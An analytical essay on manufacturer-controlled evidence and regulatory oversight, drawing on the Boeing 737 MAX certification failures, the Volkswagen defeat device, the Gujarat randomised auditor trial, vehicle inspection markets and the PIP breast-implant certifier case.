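Boeing discovered the defect in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the correction until 2020. Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it, and did not promptly tell the FAA. In August 2018 it supplied Lion Air with a manual that described a working warning. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect.

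Boeing argued that the warning gave only supplementary information, and said its senior leaders had not known about the defect until after the crash. The FAA agreed that safety rules did not require the warning, but said it had to work once it was part of the approved design. A working warning might have led Lion Air's mechanics to the faulty sensor after the aircraft's previous flight. It is less clear whether it would have helped the pilots on the day of the crash, when they already faced many other warnings.

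### Between the crashes

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had nearly the same emergency. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not record their use of the switches in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018, the next crew countered more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft crashed.

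Boeing and the FAA responded within nine days, Boeing with a bulletin on 6 November and the FAA with an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, but neither mentioned MCAS. FAA staff had included the name in a draft but deleted it. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the agency, explained that the role of MCAS was still unclear at the time and that an unfamiliar name might distract crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was clearly insufficient. It gave pilots a long list of symptoms without explaining the system that caused them, and it did not require training.

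Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information. Most MAX pilots had not known that it existed.

According to the House committee, the FAA then used its standard risk assessment method and estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not corrected. The committee described the subsequent decision to keep the aircraft flying as gambling with the public's safety.

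The FAA was relying on the directive to reduce the danger until Boeing could change the software. The estimate covered a growing fleet over decades, so the number of crashes expected in the first few months was much smaller. If the crashes were spread evenly over 45 years, there would be one every three years, and about a 13% chance of at least one in any five months. The directive should have reduced that chance further, if pilots could follow it. The second crash came less than five months after the first, which suggests that the FAA underestimated the danger or overestimated how much the directive would help, though one crash isn't enough to tell which.

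The directive's remedy could also be hard to carry out. After cutting the electrical power, pilots had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which became harder to turn as speed increased and the stabiliser moved further out of position. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel.

In January 2019 Boeing was still telling the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' training material were valid. A draft FAA review dated 8 February found gaps in the information Boeing had provided, but no breach of the rules. On 10 March the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after four MCAS activations. Three days later the FAA became the last aviation authority to ground the MAX.

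### Concealment, fragmented knowledge and weak rules

The main accounts agree on many of the facts but explain them differently.

| Account | Why the FAA did not understand MCAS | Whether certification followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | Boeing downplayed MCAS, and FAA oversight was poor | If it did, the rules were flawed |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Information was fragmented, out of date and incomplete | The process for changed aircraft was followed, but compliance with several design rules needed review |
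| Inspector general | Boeing did not document the redesign, and FAA guidance was inadequate | Yes, for the overall process |
| Boeing | It had disclosed MCAS and the wider operating range | Yes |

The 2013 plan and the undisclosed defect in the sensor warning are the best evidence of concealment in the House report, and Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors is further evidence. The 10-second test is weaker evidence because nobody has shown that a manager decided to hide it. The House committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing's silence about the test and its removal of MCAS from manuals were deceptive or merely poor judgement. But Senator Richard Blumenthal said the inspector general's 2021 audit added evidence of Boeing's "shameful concealment", The Columbian reports.

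Boeing's chief project engineer did not know how MCAS worked, and FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign but certification engineers did not. Concealment cannot explain either of these gaps. An honest manufacturer with the same fragmented documents could have misled the FAA in much the same way.

The rules made this more likely because they let Boeing reassess only part of a changed aircraft. The angle-of-attack sensors did not need a new assessment, since Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. But the sensors did affect MCAS, and the rules did not require anyone to examine that effect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended closing this gap. The inspector general blamed limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes, according to HSToday.

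The claim that certification followed the rules is therefore only partly reassuring, and it is also open to doubt. The international panel thought MCAS might count as a system for identifying stalls, in which case its vulnerability to a single failure would not have met FAA guidance. The panel also asked the FAA to review compliance with the rules on stall demonstrations, flight guidance and the flight manual. Even if the FAA approved the design correctly, aircraft whose sensor warning did not work did not match that design.

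### Would direct FAA review have caught the fault?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The panel thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the agency and a manufacturer work out how an unusual feature can comply with the rules. That work would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column. The MAX project produced 88 issue papers, but none was specifically about MCAS.

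However, the FAA kept the authority to approve both relevant safety analyses until the last few months of certification, and it did not discover the problem. Its engineers could not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser, so they lacked the information to judge it well.

Better documents might not have been enough, because the four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff knew that MCAS needed scrutiny, but their draft review still found no breach. The Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing influenced the FAA's simulator tests after the crashes, which is another reason to doubt that better documents would have been enough.

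A reviewer could have found the fault. A Boeing engineer had asked about the single sensor 15 months before certification, and an FAA engineer with the same information could have demanded a written answer. The European regulator had also recommended that Boeing submit its aircraft-wide analysis of single and multiple failures, which the company treated as an internal document. Direct review would probably have worked if FAA engineers had received the current design and then tested how ordinary airline pilots responded to a failed sensor and all the resulting alarms. If the FAA had taken back the delegated approvals and changed nothing else, its engineers would have judged the same incomplete documents.

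## What penalties and legal reforms changed

A regulator that cannot fully check a manufacturer's evidence can still try to deter cheating with heavy penalties. Suppose cheating gains a firm 100 and costs it 1,000 if the regulator finds out. If *p* is the probability of detection, the firm's expected profit from cheating is 100 − 1,000*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below one in ten.

A manufacturer that controls the evidence lowers *p*. If the chance of detection falls to 2%, the penalty has to exceed 5,000 to deter the same firm. Governments cannot keep raising penalties to compensate, because a firm can lose only what it owns and few politicians want to bankrupt a large employer.

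The calculation also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. The Volkswagen supervisors who approved the defeat device had an engine to deliver, while shareholders paid the penalties about ten years later. Once cheating has begun, a large penalty can even encourage concealment. When Volkswagen's task force estimated the possible fines in April 2014, confessing meant certain fines, while hiding the device left some chance of avoiding them. A regulator that wants firms to confess has to set much lower penalties for those that do.

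### What Volkswagen and its managers paid

In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims over its 2.0-litre diesels. Most of this was for buying back cars and compensating owners. The rest included $2.7 billion for projects to reduce NOx and $2 billion for promoting zero-emission vehicles. After pleading guilty in 2017, the company paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and was placed under an independent monitor for three years. It paid another $1.5 billion in civil penalties. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. Including recalls, lawsuits and legal fees, the scandal has cost Volkswagen about €33 billion.

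Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, so the cost came to about €3,000 per car. A device worth more than €300 per car would still have been profitable on average if the chance of exposure was below one in ten. The engineers in 2006 had reason to think the chance was low, since regulators ran only the standard tests. They also had no reason to expect costs this large, since General Motors had paid an $11 million fine for its Cadillacs.

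American courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager, received seven years. Most of the people who made the decisions were in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). Jens Hadler, who led diesel engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison. Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, received two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences, including the most senior defendant, who had sat on the Volkswagen brand's board. The case involved €2.1 billion in damage to drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany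 Over Diesel Scandal* (2025).

The German trade paper Automobilwoche reports that prosecutors had asked for sentences of no more than four years, and that the convicted men regard themselves as scapegoats. Jelden's lawyer called the verdict wrong, and the defence said it would appeal, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil gegen Ex-VW-Manager* (2025).

Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, denies wrongdoing. His separate trial opened in September 2024, but he had an accident and the court halted the trial within weeks of its opening. AFP (2025) reports that French prosecutors called in February 2025 for Volkswagen to face charges of aggravated fraud.

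### Boeing's two agreements

In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company keeps its promises. Prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken its promises. It had improved how it communicated with regulators, but had not done enough to extend its anti-fraud programme to its factories. A second agreement followed in May 2025. The table lists the terms of both agreements, taken from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

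| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1,770 million | none |
| Compensation for victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Minimum spending on compliance, quality and safety | none set | $455 million |

The two fines total $487.2 million, the legal maximum, which is twice what prosecutors estimated Boeing had gained by avoiding simulator training for pilots. A fine capped at twice the gain deters only a firm that thinks its chance of being caught is above 50%. With the compensation, Boeing's payments come to about $3.2 billion, or 13 times the estimated gain, which lowers that threshold to about 8%. Boeing lost far more from the grounding of the MAX, but the crashes led to the grounding, so a firm that expected no crash would not have counted that loss.

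Between the two agreements, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. He objected that diversity policies could affect the choice of an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025) and that Boeing could veto the choice. The 2025 agreement dropped the guilty plea and the monitor. Instead, Boeing chooses and hires a compliance consultant, who reports to the prosecutors.

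O'Connor thought the new agreement was worse. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he wrote that it failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. He called prosecutors' argument that they might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. He still dismissed the case, since a judge may not refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest.

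Some of the victims' families supported the 2025 agreement, and others tried to overturn it. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. It also held that objections to the 2021 agreement were moot, because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had rejected the challenge as premature in 2023. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its decision became final in that court on 18 June, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement, but they will get much of their information about Boeing's compliance from the company and the consultant it hired.

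### Proving what one person knew

Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the flight manual, was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. Boeing had not told the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements that MCAS would now work at low speeds, and the case depended on what Forkner knew and when.

On 15 November 2016 Forkner saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. Boeing admitted that both men then deliberately kept the information from the training group.

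The defence argued that Boeing's engineers had not told Forkner about the changes and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Godlewski's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case* quotes one juror who called the affair a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

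Boeing had admitted to a conspiracy carried out by two employees, one of whom a jury cleared of fraud. The charges were different, and O'Connor saw no contradiction, since Forkner's defence was that Boeing's corporate culture was at fault. A company can admit responsibility for its employees' acts to end a case, but to convict an individual, prosecutors have to prove that the person knew the truth, knew that the regulator did not, and meant to deceive it. Boeing's engineers knew about the redesign and Forkner knew what the FAA's training staff believed, but it is not clear that anyone knew both before the simulator session.

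German prosecutors had better evidence that supervisors knew about the software, because Volkswagen's engineers had explained it to them and they had approved it. The verdict still came almost ten years after the company was exposed. Managers who avoid learning details are harder to convict, so the threat of prison can give them a reason not to ask. A law can reduce that problem by making the company responsible for giving the regulator specific information.

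### The American law of 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires a manufacturer seeking approval of an airliner to tell the FAA about any system that acts on the flight controls without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The manufacturer must also disclose any handling problem that it needs software to correct, and keep the FAA informed as the design changes. MCAS fits both descriptions. The flight manual must also explain these automatic systems, so Boeing could no longer remove one from the manual, as it did with MCAS.

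A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum equals the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines on each MAX if its pilots had needed simulator training. Because hundreds of aircraft were on order, the penalty could deter concealment only if the FAA counted many violations.

The Act also gave the FAA a say in who makes delegated findings. Since January 2022, each new member of the ODA unit at a company that designs aircraft has needed FAA approval. The company still selects and pays them, but the FAA can now reject candidates who lack the experience or independence for the work.

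Another provision requires the FAA to review and validate a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates any non-routine task on a critical design feature. The four-second reaction time assumed for MCAS is an example, but it came from the FAA's own guidance, so the review will help only if FAA staff are willing to question their agency's assumptions as well as Boeing's.

The Act made it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with ODA members, for instance by threatening them or giving them conflicting duties. The FAA can fine these supervisors personally. These provisions address the pressure that Boeing's representatives reported in 2016, but a representative who fears retaliation may not report the interference.

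Congress later relaxed one requirement. The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after 2022, and the 737 does not have one. When two new versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements instead. Boeing (2026) announced that one of the two versions, the 737-7, received its amended type certificate in August 2026.

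### The European law of 2018

Regulation 2018/858, the EU's 2018 approval law, has applied since September 2020. Its main provisions on checks and penalties are:

- Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, with a minimum of five. In countries that do more than five tests, at least a fifth of the required number must cover emissions.
- The European Commission can test cars itself, in the laboratory or on the road.
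- If a car breaks the rules, the Commission can order a recall across the EU without waiting for the country that approved it.
- The Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, unless a country has already penalised the same breach.
- Approval authorities and test laboratories can demand access to a car's software and algorithms.
- National authorities must assess and monitor the laboratories that test cars for approval, and the Commission reviews the authorities' own procedures at least every five years.

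Even a few of these checks can affect deterrence. Germany registers about 2.8 million new cars a year, so it must run about 70 tests, at least 14 of them on emissions. If officials chose at random from 280 models, each model would have a 5% chance of an emissions test each year. Over eight years, roughly as long as Volkswagen sold its diesels in the United States, the chance of at least one test would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Tests in other countries would raise that chance.

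This is well above the one-in-ten threshold, but only if the test can reveal the device, as a road test could have revealed Volkswagen's. Officials would also do better by following up high readings from outside researchers than by choosing car models at random.

The maximum fine also helps. It is ten times what the scandal cost Volkswagen per car, so a device worth €300 per car would be profitable only if the chance of paying the full fine was below 1%. But the maximum deters only a firm that expects the Commission to impose it.

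### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Boeing's workers had opened the plug in the factory so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded that it was opened.

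The missing record mattered because a Boeing employee relies on the company's build records when certifying to the FAA that an aircraft is airworthy. Workers who remove a part are supposed to create a removal record, which stays open until someone has reinstalled and inspected the part. Boeing's employees do not certify an aircraft with an open removal record, but if nobody creates one, the paperwork looks complete.

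Prosecutors cited this weakness as one reason for finding that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing had received numerous internal reports of workers breaking the policy on removals, and the FAA had repeatedly taken action over the problem since 2019. Boeing also had hundreds of reports of workers wrongly "stamping" tasks (confirming that they had done them properly). In 2024 it disclosed that employees at its 787 factory in South Carolina had stamped incomplete work. They had not understood the stamping policy, so the cause may have been bad training more than an attempt to deceive.

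The FAA had taken over the final certification of every new MAX in 2019, so its own staff had cleared the Alaska aircraft to fly. They did not discover that bolts were missing, because a cabin panel covered the area and nothing in the records indicated a need to look behind it. The EPA had a similar problem when it repeated Volkswagen's tests in its own laboratory.

The accident was a manufacturing failure, so it provides little evidence about whether the 2020 Act had improved design approval. The next month, the expert panel required by the Act reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. It also found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking of staff for layoffs.

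Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. That is a small fraction of the price of one airliner. The FAA also limited production of the MAX to 38 a month. This limit probably put more pressure on Boeing than the fines, because it delayed sales until the FAA was satisfied. California's regulators had similarly delayed Volkswagen's sales by withholding certificates.

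### Boeing certifies finished aircraft again

Unlike a type certificate, an airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft, confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. Airways, an aviation magazine, makes the same distinction about the FAA's decision in July 2026 to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. The decision gives Boeing's staff no new authority over designs. MCAS was part of the approved design, so a perfect inspection of each finished MAX would not have removed it.

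The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It began returning that authority on 29 September 2025, when Boeing and the FAA started issuing certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that production quality findings over eight months had been "comparable" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Boeing regained authority over all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft three days later.

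Having inspectors alternate weeks is a sensible way to compare them. The same factories supply the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so if Boeing's staff consistently report fewer problems, they are probably being less strict. A before-and-after comparison could not distinguish laxer inspection from better manufacturing.

The comparison could reveal leniency if it were frequent. If Boeing built 42 MAXs a month, the limit for much of the period, each side would get at most about 170 aircraft in eight months. Suppose FAA inspectors found five problems per aircraft, or 850 in all, and Boeing's staff overlooked a fifth of a similar number and reported 680. If the problems arose independently, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 80, so it would be unlikely to explain a gap of 170 problems.

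Rare but dangerous faults are harder to detect. If one aircraft in 500 had a fault that FAA inspectors would catch and Boeing's would miss, there would be a 71% chance that none of Boeing's 170 aircraft had it. If one did, the fault would not appear among Boeing's findings, and the FAA would have to inspect the same aircraft again to discover the mistake.

The comparison also could not reveal a fault that both Boeing and the FAA would miss. Both rely on Boeing's build records, so an aircraft with missing bolts and no record of their removal could pass in either week. Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that its authority depended on the result, so its inspectors had reason to be unusually careful. The FAA's announcement did not give the number or seriousness of the findings, or specify how close the two sets had to be to count as comparable.

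The better argument for the decision is the one FAA (2025) gave when the trial began, that sharing the job of issuing final certificates with Boeing would let more FAA inspectors watch critical stages of assembly and check that mechanics were following the approved design. An inspector on the factory floor might see workers open a door plug, which the finished cabin wall would hide from an inspector who arrived at the end. The FAA has promised to continue these inspections, but they will have to cover more aircraft, since the monthly limit on MAX production had risen to 47 by that summer, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

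## When outside checkers are independent enough to help

An obvious remedy for manufacturer-controlled evidence is to bring in an outside checker, a person or body that tests or audits the firm's evidence without working for the firm. The Volkswagen case gives this remedy mixed support. Neither the EPA's laboratory nor the West Virginia team worked for Volkswagen, but the laboratory passed the cars and the team exposed them. Four questions help to show how far a firm can influence its checker:

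1. Who chooses the checker? A firm that can choose has a reason to avoid strict ones.
2. Who pays? A checker that lives on the firm's fees can lose income by reporting bad news.
3. Who decides what the checker may see? A selected sample or an announced visit can mislead even an honest checker.
4. Who checks the checker? If nobody ever repeats the work, the checker can skip it and write down an acceptable number.

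Boeing's authorized representatives had little independence from the company. Boeing appointed them, paid them and controlled much of what they saw, and the FAA had few engineers to oversee them. Volkswagen did not choose the EPA's laboratory or employ its staff, but it hid the software from the laboratory.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed two of these answers completely and strengthened a third. Since 1996, a court scheme there has required highly polluting factories to hire a private environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

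The scheme's written rules were strict. Audit teams needed specified qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could ban an auditor for false reports and cut off the water and electricity of a plant that submitted no report.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave most of them only a cursory review.

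The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants they found eligible in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the usual one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A common fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year |
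| Who decided what the auditor saw | The rules listed the pollutants, and the plant knew the date of each visit | No change |
| Who checked the auditor | The regulator, but seldom in practice | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings |

College staff made unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit. They were experienced because the colleges audited Gujarat's most polluting plants. The colleges never audited the kind of plant in the trial, so they did not compete for its business.

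In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant *p*, they calculated

Δₚ = (*a*ₚ − *b*ₚ) / σₚ

where *a*ₚ is the auditor's reading, *b*ₚ is the back-check reading and σₚ is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged these scores for water and for air, then took the mean of the two. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored 0, and one whose readings were typically a standard deviation too low scored −1. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

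### The effects on false reports and pollution

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the usual system without warning their auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. The back-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that band. Auditors had also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

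The next table covers all the pollutants, with approximate percentages calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Share of readings within the limit | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false passes, but its auditors still reported too many dust readings just below the limit (39%, against 14% in the back-checks).

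About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The estimated overall reduction drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

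This pattern matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were below 1.5 times the limit. More truthful reports gave a plant a reason to clean up mainly if the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Which of the changes worked

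Plants were randomly assigned to the new system, so the trial is strong evidence that the system as a whole made reports more truthful. The trial cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system received all of them.

The evidence that the accuracy bonus helped is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its earlier trend, just when the bonus began, and the usual system showed no such jump. However, the researchers had also just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, and this feedback may have contributed to the jump. Auditors in the new system were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before the bonus began, so not all of the improvement depended on it.

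The evidence for back-checks is more tentative. After a back-check at one of its plants, an audit firm also tended to report more accurately at plants in the usual system, perhaps because it realised the colleges might visit those too.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms or from firms having more money, which they could have spent on better work at every plant.

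The trial did not isolate the effects of random assignment, the common fund or the higher fee. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing the work if nobody checked it, and back-checks would be a weak threat if plants could still hire lenient auditors. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Their reasoning is plausible, but a government that adopted only one of the changes could not count on the 80% reduction.

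### Choosing a checker and paying one

Vehicle inspections help separate the effect of choosing a checker from the effect of paying one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. But most stations were garages or dealers that also wanted car owners' repair business, and an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year.

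Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by less than 0.1 percentage points. About 93% of cars already passed, so with one more rival nearby, stations passed roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect was small, but its pattern was consistent with leniency. It was concentrated among cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and was larger at new stations that still had to win customers. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles showed no such increase.

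In Chile, competition had a much larger effect. The government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and its tenders also set the price. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to study what happened when a new firm entered. The share of cars passing the full inspection at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test rose from 90% to about 95%, roughly halving the failure rate. Air pollution recorded nearby rose by about 20%.

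The increase was sharpest where drivers previously had only one firm to go to. This may explain the small effect in New York, where many drivers already had several stations within reach. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete.

Chilean drivers paid for their inspections before and after the new firm arrived, so payment alone cannot explain the change. The new firm gave them the power to take their business elsewhere. The researchers recommend either having one firm per area or assigning drivers to stations. Neither would stop a lazy or corrupt inspector, so someone would still have to check the inspectors' work.

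Who pays the checker can matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

European carmakers also chose and paid the laboratories that tested their new models for approval. That gave the laboratories a commercial reason to be lenient, but Volkswagen's defeat device would have fooled even an honest laboratory.

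### A certifier that did not compare two numbers

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to more than 400,000 women in 68 countries, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. EU law required a notified body, a certifier designated by a member state, to approve the company's quality system. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. From October 2002, PIP used a silicone gel that was not in its approved design.

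TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited repeatedly but did not find the gel, because PIP's employees hid it when they learned an audit was coming. French government inspectors found it in March 2010. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed, since they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

PIP's own records could have exposed the fraud much sooner. The company deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database, but it did not falsify the records of its purchases of the approved gel. In 2004 it bought none of the approved gel and made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department that November.

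Courts disagreed for years about whether the certifier should have compared those figures. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they must take all necessary steps to fulfil their duties if there is evidence that a device may break the rules.

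France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, set aside the appeal ruling in October 2018. It faulted the certifier for not reviewing PIP's raw-material records, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). Two appeal courts then found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted the claims of 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered the company to pay each woman €3,000. The Paris court limited the company's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

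In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties. The missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, which would have revealed the gel. But the Cour de cassation overturned the compensation order because the Aix judges had counted the harm from April 2001, before the fraud began. It sent that part of the case to a court in Lyon.

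TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the certifier's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants, and that criminal courts recognised the certifier as a victim of PIP's fraud. TÜV Rheinland also told the Cour de cassation that tracing one gel among PIP's many raw materials would have required complicated accounting. That may be true if PIP had bought slightly too little of the gel, but a year without any purchases is much easier to notice.

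Under the European ruling, a certifier has to investigate further only when it has evidence of a problem, but that evidence may be in records it has no general duty to open. TÜV Rheinland's failure to notice the anomaly was hard to excuse because its auditors had checked the purchasing department. A certifier that had never checked that department might have had a better defence.

PIP chose its certifier, but the 2023 judgment concerned what the auditors examined, not whether they had favoured a client. A certifier chosen at random and paid from public funds could also have missed the gel if it had announced its visits and reviewed only procedures. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) treats private certification of medical devices as one of the more hopeful precedents for regulating AI. The PIP case shows that such a system needs rules about certifiers' access as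 well as about who may certify.

### Expertise, secrets and checklists

Critics object that outside checkers may not understand a complicated product. In Gujarat, the researchers dealt with this by choosing back-checkers who did similar work but had no stake in the plants under review. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning checkers for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a firm's business. The firm still should not decide whether to renew the assignment, or the checker will again have a reason to please it. The fee must also cover a full audit, or even an expert will do a poor job.

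Firms also worry that checkers will leak their secrets. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, points out that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Some checks also need very little secret information. The Aix court noted that TÜV Rheinland could have asked the supplier of the approved gel how much it had delivered to PIP. Secrecy can justify limits on who sees a document and where, but a firm with something to hide will make the same argument, so the firm should not make the final decision on those limits.

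A harder objection to answer is that outsiders check only what is on their checklist. The Gujarat auditors filled in a standard form for a fixed list of pollutants. The new system made the numbers on the form more accurate, but it could not reveal a pollutant that the form left out. A checker needs the freedom to arrive unannounced, choose some of its own tests (as California's regulators did with Volkswagen) and follow up anything odd. But a checker with more discretion is harder to supervise, because there may be no standard result to compare with its findings.

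### From chimney readings to software

The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked only because two people who measured the same chimney properly should get similar numbers. But two engineers who assess flight software may disagree in good faith, or agree and both be wrong. If the FAA had paid reviewers of MCAS according to how closely their conclusions matched a second reviewer's, anyone who questioned the standard four-second reaction time would probably have lost money.

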